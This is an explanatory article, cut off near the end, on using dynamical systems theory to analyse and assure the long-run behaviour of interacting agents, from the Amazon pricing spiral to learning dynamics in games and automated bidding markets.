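# Using dynamical systems theory to predict and assure the long-run behaviour of multi-agent systems

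## Describing a group of agents as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a set of variables together with a rule for how they change over time. Physicists use dynamical systems to describe pendulums and planets, and ecologists use them to describe predators and prey. They can also describe a group of interacting agents, where an agent is anything that acts on what it observes, such as a pricing program, a trading algorithm, a robot, or a language model with access to tools. Each agent's next action depends on what the others have just done, so the group's state changes as they act. In the long run, the group may settle into a fixed state, repeat a cycle, wander without ever repeating itself, or move far away to a state nobody wanted.

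Anyone who deploys a group of agents would like to know beforehand how it will behave in the long run. In engineering, *assurance* means a claim that a system will stay within acceptable behaviour, together with the evidence and assumptions that justify it. Testing agents one at a time gives weak assurance about a group, because problems may arise from how the agents respond to each other. Dynamical systems theory has tools for analysing such problems.

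### States, rules and where trajectories end

The *state* is the list of variables that, together with the update rule, determines what the system does next, or the odds of each outcome. In chess, it is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about the past, such as whether a king has already moved. If two situations match on every listed variable but have different futures (or different odds, if the system is random), the list is missing a variable. The *update rule* takes the state at one moment to the state at the next, written $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. In a game between two chess programs, it is the way each program picks its move. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from a given start, which in chess is the game as played.

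Suppose five agents each vote A or B, and after every round all five switch to whatever the majority chose. "All A" is a *fixed point*, a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and so is "all B". Both are also *attractors*, meaning that trajectories from nearby starts approach them and do not leave. The *basin of attraction* of "all A" is the set of starting votes with at least three As. An attractor can also be a loop of states, called a *limit cycle*. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 sends the room round the same loop of temperatures whatever temperature it starts at. Mathematicians have never quite settled on a general definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on which definition was most useful and proposed one based on where almost all starting points probably end up.

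A *bifurcation* is a change in the number, type or stability of attractors when a parameter crosses a threshold. For example, a plastic ruler squeezed lightly from both ends stays straight, but past a certain load the straight position becomes unstable and the ruler bows to the left or right.

The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate (positive) or come together (negative). The rule $x \to 4x(1-x)$ keeps any number between 0 and 1 inside that range, but for typical starting values its exponent is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so a small error doubles at each step on average. An error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps. Bounded, non-repeating behaviour with this kind of error growth is called *chaos*.

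A system with random updates may keep changing state even though the long-run share of time it spends in each state is fixed. For example, an agent might go idle with probability 0.1 at each step when it is working, and return to work with probability 0.3 when it is idle. In the long run it works 75 per cent of the time. This 75/25 split is its *stationary distribution*, the distribution over states that the update rule preserves.

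### Testing whether a fixed point is stable

A fixed point matters in practice only if the system returns to it after a disturbance. The standard test is to move the state a small displacement $\delta$ away from the fixed point. One step later, the displacement is approximately $J\delta$, where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial F_i / \partial x_j$ at the fixed point. Each entry measures how much the next value of $x_i$ responds to the present value of $x_j$. The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks displacements along certain directions. If every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, all small displacements die away. If any has absolute value above 1, some displacements grow. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive.

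In continuous time the rule becomes $dx/dt = G(x)$, and a displacement along one of those directions changes as $e^{\lambda t}$. The fixed point is therefore stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $G$ has a negative real part.

The continuous-time and discrete-time versions of the test can give different results for what looks like the same system. Theorists often analyse agents as if they adjusted smoothly, whereas software adjusts in steps, roughly $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta G(x_t)$ with step size $\eta$. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the smooth system becomes $1 + \eta\lambda$ in the stepped one. If $\lambda = -3$, the smooth system is stable, and so is a program with $\eta = 0.1$, whose multiplier is 0.7. With $\eta = 1$ the multiplier is $-2$, so each step overshoots the equilibrium and doubles the distance from it. A proof that the smooth system is stable therefore does not by itself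 show that the program is stable.

The test is also local, so it doesn't show how large a nudge the system can recover from. The five voters at "all A" return to it if one or two of them flip, but move to "all B" if three do.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from more than $1.7 million. Eisen checked the page over the following days and found that the seller profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

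Each rule makes commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book, hoped its better customer ratings would attract a buyer, and needed enough margin to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in.

Write $p_t$ and $b_t$ for the prices of profnath and bordeebook after round $t$. Then $p_{t+1} = 0.9983\,b_t$ and $b_{t+1} = 1.270589\,p_{t+1}$, which together give

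$$b_{t+1} = 1.2684\,b_t .$$

The product of the two factors exceeds 1, so both prices rise by about 27 per cent a round, double roughly every three rounds, and have no upper limit. Starting from the prices on the day of the discovery, the rule gives this trajectory:

| Round | profnath (dollars) | bordeebook (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,730,046 | 2,198,178 |
| 1 | 2,194,441 | 2,788,233 |
| 2 | 2,783,493 | 3,536,675 |
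| 5 | 5,680,526 | 7,217,614 |
| 10 | 18,651,742 | 23,698,698 |

The starting prices appear in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, and all the prices below them are calculated by multiplication. The calculated prices fit what Eisen saw. On the second day both prices were near $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart, and by that evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. The calculated price for the tenth round is within fifty dollars of the peak on 18 April. Ten rounds also fit the dates in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which cites CNN in reporting that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April.

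The only fixed point of this system has both prices at zero. If both programs update at the same moment, the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9983 \\ 1.270589 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about $\pm 1.126$, outside the unit circle. The zeros on the diagonal are worth a look. They mean that neither program's current price affects its own next price. Had either seller frozen its price, the other's program would have settled in a single step and stayed put, and a tester who ran each program against a static market would have found nothing wrong. All of the instability sits in the *coupling*, the influence of one agent's state on another agent's update.

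A different markup would not have fixed the problem either. The system has a bifurcation at a markup of 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. Below this threshold both prices fall towards zero, above it they grow without limit, and exactly at it any pair of prices that satisfies both rules stays unchanged. Prices do not settle at a sensible level on either side of the threshold. Eisen pointed out that the rules lacked a built-in sanity check. A ceiling of 200 dollars on bordeebook's price would have created a new fixed point, at 200 and 199.66 dollars, which attracts every positive starting price.

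On 19 April somebody noticed, and profnath's price fell to 106.23 dollars. Bordeebook's soon followed to 134.97 dollars, 1.27 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath's program had also gone back to its old rule, bordeebook's price would have passed a million dollars again after 38 rounds, because the reset changed the system's state without changing the rule that had driven the price up.

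### What the state contains

For the booksellers, the state is just two numbers. Other groups need a longer list, and its contents depend on what changes during the period of interest.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that adapt from agents that do not. When strategies are fixed, the variables are the agents' actions and the state of their environment. The strategies are part of the update rule, along with fixed parameters such as the weights of a neural network. The pricing programs have fixed strategies, and so does a group of neural networks, however complicated, if nobody trains them further after deployment.

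When agents learn, their strategies become variables, and the learning algorithm becomes the update rule, with settings such as the learning rate as its parameters. For two agents that each choose between two actions, the state could be a pair of probabilities, which is a point in a square. For neural networks in training, the state is all the weights, plus whatever the training software stores from earlier steps. If bordeebook's program had adjusted its markup every week based on its sales, the markup would have been a variable instead of a parameter, and it could have drifted across the 1.0017 threshold without anyone changing a setting.

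Language-model agents fall somewhere between these cases. Their weights usually stay fixed during a task, but their behaviour changes as text accumulates in their context, so the state has to include that text. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which concerns the training of teams of language models, defines the state as the dialogue history, task prompt or shared memory, and a trajectory as the series of states, outputs and active agents at each step. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines the state more broadly, as everything an agent retains: goals, summaries, code, files and the results of tool calls. The broader definition is safer for a working system, because two agents with the same transcript but different files on disk can act differently at the next step.

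States of this kind can be counted in principle, but their number grows quickly. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a deliberately small model in which agents meet in pairs, each proposes one of two words, and each remembers at most the last $H$ exchanges. Each remembered exchange has four possibilities (two words sent, two received), so an agent has $(4^{H+1}-1)/3$ possible memories. With $H = 5$, one agent has 1,365 possible memories and ten agents have about $2 \times 10^{31}$ joint states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a real language model as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. The state is the contents of the context window, the text a model can take in at once. The paper puts the number of possible one-step transitions for GPT-3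 at about $10^{9632}$, compared with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens (words or word fragments) of training text.

Nobody can write out an update rule of that size, and tools add to the difficulty. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), language-model agents act on the world through calls whose effects no one has modelled, so only the distribution of trajectories can be analysed. An engineer could have worked out the result of the booksellers' two factors on paper, but has to run a team of language models many times and count the outcomes.

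Counting transitions works when the task is small enough. Song and colleagues gave each of three models from 2025 a word whose letters add up to 100 (A is 1, Z is 26), asked for another such word, and estimated the probability of each transition from 20,000 generations per model. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash thirteen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only five. Gemini eventually alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. No one designed this two-state loop, and it would not have been visible in a single prompt and answer.

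### Destabilising dynamics

Game theorists usually judge a group of agents by its *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. They usually ask whether an equilibrium exists and how good its outcome is. Hammond and colleagues consider this view too static for agents that keep adapting to one another. Finding an equilibrium does not show whether the agents will ever reach it, or what will happen on the way.

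Their example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Its designers chose that rule because it makes honest bidding, or bidding one's true value, each bidder's best option whatever the others do, which is a very strong form of equilibrium. Yet in work they cite by Paes Leme and colleagues, automated bidding agents can fail to converge to honest bids.

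"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes the group as a nonlinear dynamical system and names "destabilising dynamics" as one of seven risk factors in multi-agent AI. The term refers to the dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability, including damaging runaway effects, that can arise when agents adapt to one another. The report lists feedback loops (the best-known example is the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market), cycles, chaos, abrupt changes of regime (which it identifies with bifurcations), and shifts in the conditions an agent faces because other agents have changed.

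The definition relies heavily on adaptation, perhaps too heavily, since the two pricing programs learned nothing and their prices still spiralled upward. Hammond and colleagues cite the case themselves as a simple and amusing feedback loop, though their description of bots "repeatedly lowering and raising their prices" is slightly inaccurate. In Eisen's record, both prices only rose until the reset. Profnath undercut its rival every day by raising its own price to just below the rival's.

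They also grant that a cycle is not necessarily risky in itself. "Unstable" and "unacceptable" are therefore different properties, and anyone making a safety argument has to specify which one it is about.

### Four claims an assurance case might make

"The system is stable" can stand for at least four different promises:

- It settles: from every permitted start, the trajectory approaches a fixed point.
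- It stays within bounds: the trajectory never leaves a stated set of acceptable states.
- Its long-run average is acceptable, for instance the average price or the average rate of errors.
- Its course can be forecast, to a stated accuracy and over a stated period.

The other promises do not depend on settling, although people tend to focus on it as if they did. Suppose one of two agents copies the other's last action, while the other does the opposite of the first agent's last action. With actions 0 and 1, the pair goes from (0,0) to (0,1) to (1,1) to (1,0) and back to (0,0) forever, so it never settles. But it also never leaves those four states, each agent plays each action exactly half the time, and anyone who knows the rule can predict what the pair will do on the millionth step. If all four states are acceptable, the last three promises hold in full.

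The last three can also occur without each other. The chaotic rule $x \to 4x(1-x)$ stays between 0 and 1, and its long-run average is one half from almost every starting point, but forecasts fail within a few dozen steps. The booksellers' prices had no bound and no finite long-run average, yet Eisen could predict them to five significant digits. In dollars, the gap between two nearby trajectories grew by 27 per cent a round, which gives a positive Lyapunov exponent of 0.24. But the prices grew just as fast, so an error of one per cent at the start was still one per cent at the peak.

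Claims about averages suit systems that involve chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) sets out the standard result for a simple text generator that picks each token based on the few before it. If every context can eventually lead to every other, and the chain has no fixed period, then the share of time it spends in each context converges to a unique stationary distribution, even though the text never stops changing. Zekri and colleagues likewise proved that a language model with a finite vocabulary and context window has exactly one stationary distribution when it generates text without end, whatever the prompt.

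That is rather weak assurance, because the convergence can take longer than any deployment. Their toy model had two tokens, a window of three and only 14 states. The chain needed about 300 steps to converge at a temperature of 1 (temperature sets how random the choice of token is) and 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps.

The same proof relies on every full window of text having some chance, however small, of leading to every other. A model with this property will eventually produce any given string if it runs for long enough, including the strings its developers most want to rule out. Developers can therefore promise bounds only as a probability over a stated period, or by relying on something outside the model, such as a filter on its outputs or a sampler that removes some tokens altogether.

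An acceptable average also doesn't guarantee that a system stays within bounds. A power grid's frequency can average exactly 50 hertz over a year that included two blackouts.

It is hard to prove that a system will settle. The usual proof needs a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every trajectory, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Song and colleagues looked for a similar quantity in a language-model agent that proposed formulas to fit data. They found an expression that fell in about 70 per cent of the agent's more likely transitions and rose in about 26 per cent. This is decent evidence that the agent tends to move in a particular direction, but it is far from a proof.

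Proving that a system will settle still leaves open where it will settle and whether that outcome is desirable. With a markup below 1.0017, the booksellers' prices would have settled at zero. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside at random will eventually get past each other, but nobody can predict on which side.

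## Why agents that learn from each other often cycle

Unlike the two booksellers, who never changed their pricing rules, learning agents change their rules to correct their mistakes. Each correction changes what the other agents ought to do, so the group may not settle down. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to play more rock gives its opponent a reason to play more paper, which makes scissors attractive, and so on. Whether this cycling dies out, goes on forever or gets wilder depends on the game, the learning rule and the size of the steps. For simple games, we can work out the answer exactly.

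### From a learning rule to the replicator equation

*Multiplicative weights* is a standard learning rule. An agent plays each action $i$ with probability $x_i$. After each round it works out the payoff $v_i$ that each action would have earned on average against the others' current behaviour, and updates

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j x_j e^{\eta v_j}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The exponential rewards good actions, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

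For small $\eta$, $e^{\eta v}$ is approximately $1 + \eta v$. The numerator becomes $x_i(1 + \eta v_i)$ and the denominator $1 + \eta \bar v$, where $\bar v = \sum_j x_j v_j$ is the agent's average payoff. To first order, the new probability is $x_i + \eta x_i (v_i - \bar v)$. If each round lasts a time $\eta$, letting $\eta$ shrink to zero gives

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(v_i - \bar v).$$

This is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to model strategies competing in a population. The bracket is the action's advantage over the average, so better-than-average actions gain probability and worse ones lose it. The factor $x_i$ makes the change proportional to the action's current probability, so a rare action grows slowly at first and an action with probability zero stays at zero.

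A cruder rule leads to the same equation. In *Cross learning*, an agent sees only the reward $r$ of the action it actually played. It raises that action's probability by $\alpha r (1 - x_i)$ and lowers every other probability by $\alpha r x_j$. Action $i$ comes up with probability $x_i$, so its expected change is

$$\alpha x_i v_i (1 - x_i) - \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha x_j v_j x_i = \alpha x_i (v_i - \bar v).$$

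As the steps shrink, the noise in individual runs averages out and Cross learning follows the replicator equation. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) attributes the proof to work from the late 1990s.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability $p$ and the mismatcher with probability $q$, the replicator equation becomes

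$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -2q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

The only Nash equilibrium has both players at one half. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian there are $\pm i$, with real part zero, so the linear test does not show whether the equilibrium is stable.

A conserved quantity decides it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $\sum_i x_i^* \ln (x_i^*/x_i)$ measures how far an agent's play $x$ is from its equilibrium play $x^*$. It is zero when the two agree, and grows without limit as the probability of any action that the equilibrium uses approaches zero. Summed over both players, it is

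$$H = -\tfrac12 \ln\big(4p(1-p)\big) - \tfrac12 \ln\big(4q(1-q)\big).$$

The first term changes at the rate $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and the second at minus that rate, so $H$ is constant. When one player moves away from equilibrium, the other moves closer by the same amount.

Suppose the matcher starts at $p = 0.8$ and the mismatcher at $q = 0.5$. The mismatcher drifts towards tails, the matcher follows, and $(p, q)$ passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before returning to (0.8, 0.5). Both probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8, but the system never settles.

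The loop the players follow depends on where they start, so these loops are not limit cycles. A small disturbance moves the players to a neighbouring loop, and they have no tendency to return to the original one.

### Recurrence in larger games

With more agents or more actions, the path may not close up exactly, but the system often still has *Poincaré recurrence*, which means that from almost every starting state it returns arbitrarily close to that state infinitely often. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system has this property if its trajectories stay bounded and its update rule preserves volume, so that a set of starting states may stretch and fold but keeps the same volume.

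*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that both conditions hold in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It describes each agent by the accumulated differences in payoff between its actions. The rate at which these differences change depends only on the opponent's actions, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero and the flow preserves volume. A conserved quantity like $H$ keeps the differences bounded.

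The theorem requires an *interior* equilibrium, one in which every agent plays every action with positive probability. It holds for a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights in continuous time, and the agents may use different rules from that family. It also extends to networks in which each linked pair plays a zero-sum game. For the replicator equation, *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the zero-sum condition to *rescaled* zero-sum networks, in which the agents' payoffs, multiplied by fixed positive weights, sum to zero whatever the agents do. The weighted sum of the agents' divergences is then conserved, although each agent's own divergence rises and falls.

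If a two-player zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, actions that aren't part of any equilibrium die out, and the players cycle among the rest. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. Boone and Piliouras (2019) also proved, in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, that when a single population plays against itself, the replicator dynamics are recurrent if and only if there is an interior equilibrium.

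Recurrence can help or hinder assurance, because almost every trajectory that enters an open region of states, good or bad, will return to it infinitely often. The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how long a return will take. Skoulakis and colleagues note that the upper bound on the expected return time grows exponentially with the number of agents. To illustrate, they let 64 players each control the colour of one pixel in a picture of the Pokémon character Pikachu. A rough likeness of the picture returned within several hundred iterations, but a clearer one took more than 100,000.

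### What discrete steps do

Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, write $x = p - \tfrac12$ and $y = q - \tfrac12$. The equations reduce to $dx/dt = y$ and $dy/dt = -x$, which is motion in a circle. A program that takes steps of size $\eta$ computes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_t .$$

This is also plain gradient learning for two agents when one tries to increase the product $xy$ and the other tries to reduce it. The squared distance from equilibrium after a step is

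$$(x + \eta y)^2 + (y - \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2),$$

so the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ each time. With $\eta = 0.1$ that is half a per cent per step, and the distance is about 1.64 times its original size after 100 steps, or roughly one and a half laps. Cutting $\eta$ to 0.01 reduces the growth over the same stretch of time to about 5 per cent, at the cost of ten times as many steps. No positive step size removes it.

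Multiplicative weights has the same fault. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran it on rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1, starting both agents fairly close to equal probabilities. The summed divergence rose from 0.036 to 1.202 in 2,000 steps. This calculation swaps the two distributions in the divergence formula, so it isn't quite the conserved quantity, but the two nearly agree at the start and a closed loop could not produce such a large rise. A log of each agent's win rate against its current opponent would have looked flat throughout, because the two strategies rotate together.

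The bound from 0.2 to 0.8 in matching pennies therefore holds for the equation itself, but a program that approximates the equation will eventually go outside that range. Zhang and colleagues also point out that as play drifts towards the boundary, some probabilities become so small that numerical errors start to matter.

### Games in which learning settles

The cycling disappears if both players instead win 1 when the coins agree and lose 1 when they differ. The only change to the equations is the sign of $dq/dt$. Both players then end up on heads if $p + q$ starts above 1, and on tails if it starts below 1.

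This is a *potential game*. There is a single function $\Phi$ of everyone's actions such that whenever one agent switches, its payoff changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. Drivers choosing routes through a road network, where each road's delay depends only on the number of cars on it, are another example. Under the replicator equation, the expected value of $\Phi$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_{\text{agents}} \sum_i x_i (v_i - \bar v)^2 .$$

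No term can be negative, so $\Phi$ rises until every action in use earns its agent the same payoff, and $-\Phi$ is a Lyapunov function. For a single learner with a fixed objective, the objective itself always plays the same role as $\Phi$. Agents with different objectives generally have no common quantity to improve, and as the next section explains, no learning rule in a broad natural class converges in every game.

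The guarantee is fairly tolerant of noise. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026) proved that ordinary gradient learning reaches the set of Nash equilibria in a class that includes potential games with smooth concave potentials, even if the noise does not fade as the agents approach equilibrium. Their error bound after $t$ steps shrinks like $\log(t)/t^{1/3}$, so making it ten times smaller takes more than a thousand times as many steps. Large step sizes are more dangerous than noise, and can produce chaos even in potential games, as a later section shows.

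Agents in a potential game can also end up at the worse of two equilibria. Garrido-Merchán describes a stag hunt in which two agents earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that agent earns 1 and the other still earns 3. The potential is highest when both hunt hare, because hunting stag is risky if the partner might not join in. When the agents revise their choices one at a time with a little randomness, they spend more of their time both hunting hare as the randomness shrinks, up to 99.995 per cent in the least noisy case.

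### Ruling out chaos from the wiring

Most real groups play neither zero-sum nor potential games, and their payoffs may not be known precisely. The *Poincaré–Bendixson theorem* gives a weaker guarantee that applies more widely. A smooth continuous-time system with two variables and finitely many fixed points cannot be chaotic, because trajectories in a plane cannot cross. Each bounded trajectory must approach a fixed point, a periodic loop, or a set of fixed points joined by connecting trajectories.

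The theorem does not hold in general for three variables. However, Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, showed that the same three outcomes are the only possible ones for any number of learning agents, provided that each agent has two actions and at most one other agent affects its payoff. For example, the agents could form a ring in which each responds only to the neighbour on its left. The payoff values can be anything, so an engineer could check the condition from a diagram of who influences whom.

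The theorem's result depends on its conditions. Czechowski and Piliouras also simulated a game with three agents and two actions each in which every agent affected every other, and play approached a chaotic attractor. The theorem also covers only continuous time, so it doesn't apply to a program that takes large steps.

Systems that cannot be chaotic can still cycle, and agents sometimes do better in a cycle than at equilibrium. In a three-agent ring from the same paper, an agent gets 1 or $p$ for playing differently from its neighbour, depending on which way round they differ, and nothing for playing the same. For $p = 8$, the three agents' payoffs total about 2.67 at the equilibrium, but almost every trajectory approaches a cycle through the corners of the strategy space, where the total is 9.

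### What averages hide

In matching pennies, the players never reach equilibrium, but their average behaviour does. To see why, rewrite the matcher's equation in terms of the log-odds of heads:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p}{1-p} = 2(2q - 1).$$

We can add up both sides over a period $T$ and divide by $T$. Since $p$ stays between fixed limits, the total change in its log-odds is bounded, so the left side shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The average of $2q - 1$ therefore also shrinks to zero, so the mismatcher shows heads half the time on average. Skoulakis and colleagues proved the general version, for both strategies and payoffs, in rescaled zero-sum networks with a unique interior equilibrium.

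An average that matches the equilibrium is reassuring if only a total over time matters, such as money won and lost, but much less so if behaviour at each moment matters. For example, a security patrol that learns against an intruder may spend half its time on average at each of two gates, as the equilibrium requires, and still leave one of them almost unguarded for a week.

The same problem affects anyone who trains agents against each other and deploys the final version. Garrido-Merchán's example is *fictitious play*, in which each agent plays the best reply to the other's past frequencies. In matching pennies, the frequency of heads reached 0.5025 after 20,000 steps. But at every step each agent played heads or tails with certainty, so an opponent who knew its current strategy could have won every time. Only the average strategy was good, and anyone who wants to use it has to store it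 or train it separately.

Averages also respond slowly to change. If the game changes after a year, the first year's play still makes up a tenth of the average nine years later. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 steps. After each change, two methods related to the replicator equation adapted far more slowly than a rule that compares each action's current payoff with the average payoff.

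Outside zero-sum games, the average may not approach a Nash equilibrium. In general, the only guarantee is that no agent could have done better on average by sticking to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that outcomes satisfying this condition can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do.

### Optimistic updates

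Since the outward spiral comes from reacting to where the opponent was, one remedy is to guess where the opponent is going. The *optimistic gradient* method assumes that the gradient will change by as much in the next step as it did in the last one. For the pair above, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 2\eta y_t - \eta y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 2\eta x_t + \eta x_{t-1}.$$

Solving this for $\eta = 0.1$ shows that the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about half a per cent per step. After 100 steps it is about 0.6 times its original size, compared with 1.64 for the plain method. Here the agents' current strategies converge, so no averaging is needed.

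*A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) credits the method to Popov in 1980 and notes that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights also converges in zero-sum games. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026) confirm in *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* that the distance to equilibrium falls by at least a constant factor per step in two-player games with unbounded variables and a payoff that is a product like $xy$. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends this kind of rate to harmonic games, which involve conflicting interests and are in a sense the opposite of potential games.

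In the example above, the guarantee requires a step size below about 0.58, because the prediction overshoots at larger ones. It also requires both agents to use the method, which matters in deployment because an operator usually controls only one side of a competitive market. If only one agent uses it, with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance still grows in the long run by about half a per cent per 100 steps, a hundred times slower than before.

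Delayed feedback is another problem, because agents often learn the result of an action only some steps later. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) tested a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors with a delay of four steps. Agents that put a weight of three or four on the prediction spiralled away from equilibrium, while those that used a weight of five or six converged. Even when the standard method converges, Fujimoto and colleagues found that its convergence time grows with the fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay makes learning about 32 times slower. Predicting further ahead reduces this growth to slightly more than the square of the delay. Optimistic methods are not guaranteed to converge in general games that are neither zero-sum nor closely related to zero-sum games.

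### Automated bidding

Online advertising is probably the largest market in which such learners meet. Advertisers rarely set bids by hand. They give a program a target, such as at most two dollars per sale, and it adjusts the bids. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, modelled a common design. Bidder $i$ bids a multiple $m_i$ of its estimated value for each advertising slot, and the multiple follows

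$$\frac{dm_i}{dt} = U_i(m),$$

where $U_i$ is the value won minus the price paid, with values scaled to include the target. If the bidder is beating its target it bids higher to win more, and if it is overspending it bids lower. This is how a simple thermostat controller works.

In a version of the market with two bidders and smoothly distributed values, every bounded trajectory settles. Raising a bidder's multiplier above 1 always reduces that bidder's surplus, so areas in the plane of multipliers shrink over time, which rules out closed loops.

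With three bidders, the bids can fail to settle. In one example, the bidders form a ring, and each one's bid sets the price the next one pays. When the first bids more, the second pays more and has to cut back. This lowers the price for the third, which then bids more and raises the price for the first. Simulated trajectories from different starts all approached the same cycle. Unlike the loops in matching pennies, this is a limit cycle, so it persists after a small disturbance. A ring of four bidders settled into one of two patterns of alternating high and low bids, while a ring of five cycled. Nine bidders in three linked rings produced *quasi-periodic* motion, which combines two rhythms that never line up exactly.

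Each bidder still meets its target on average. The average of $U_i$ over a period $T$ is the total change in $m_i$ divided by $T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows if the multipliers stay bounded. An advertiser who looks only at the monthly return could miss the cycling.

These results are for second-price auctions, where winners pay the runner-up's bid, and changing the format made a large difference. When Paes Leme and colleagues blended in a first-price rule, under which winners pay their own bids, one of their oscillating markets settled once the second-price share fell to around 85 per cent. They also proved that under a pure first-price rule, all multipliers converge to 1 in any market. However, scaling every bid by the same factor may not be a bidder's best strategy in a first-price auction, so advertisers might switch to programs that the proof does not cover.

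Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, found that second-price markets can be chaotic as well as cyclic. They built a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a well-known chaotic electronic circuit, and estimated a Lyapunov exponent of 0.142, which means that small errors double about every five units of time. In discrete time, a simpler market with two bidders and two slots can also be chaotic. If each bidder values its favourite slot at 2 and the other at 1, and both start with the same multiplier $m$, the update is $m \leftarrow m e^{\eta(2 - m)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier settles at 2 for step sizes below 1, alternates between 1 and 3 at about 1.1, and is chaotic from about 1.61. Forbidding multipliers below 1 removes the chaos in this example, but a two-step alternation remains.

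The bidders in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) follow a different rule, and their bids provably converge, up to an error proportional to the step size.

Anagnostides and colleagues found that chaotic bidding lowered average revenue and average total value in one market but not in another. In the two-bidder market, both averages stayed at 4, the same as when bidding settled. In the second market, where one bidder faced a range of minimum prices, both fell far below their equilibrium value of 2.

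## What can be predicted when learning does not reach an equilibrium

Two theorems show that, under fairly mild conditions, no learning rule settles at a Nash equilibrium in every game. Computing a game's equilibria therefore does not always predict the long-run behaviour of the agents playing it. One can still make a coarser prediction by listing the places where play may end up.

### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

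In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule *uncoupled* if the change in an agent's strategy does not depend on the other agents' payoffs. The change may depend on the agent's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, so uncoupled learners still react to each other. Multiplicative weights and gradient learning are uncoupled. The condition is natural because agents can often see what others do but seldom know their payoffs.

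The theorem concerns families of similar games, each with exactly one Nash equilibrium. It shows that for some families, no uncoupled rule that runs in continuous time and changes smoothly with the strategies converges to the equilibrium in every game. Convergence here requires the equilibrium to be stable by the eigenvalue test, meaning that every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The theorem assumes nothing else about the rule, not even that it improves anyone's payoff.

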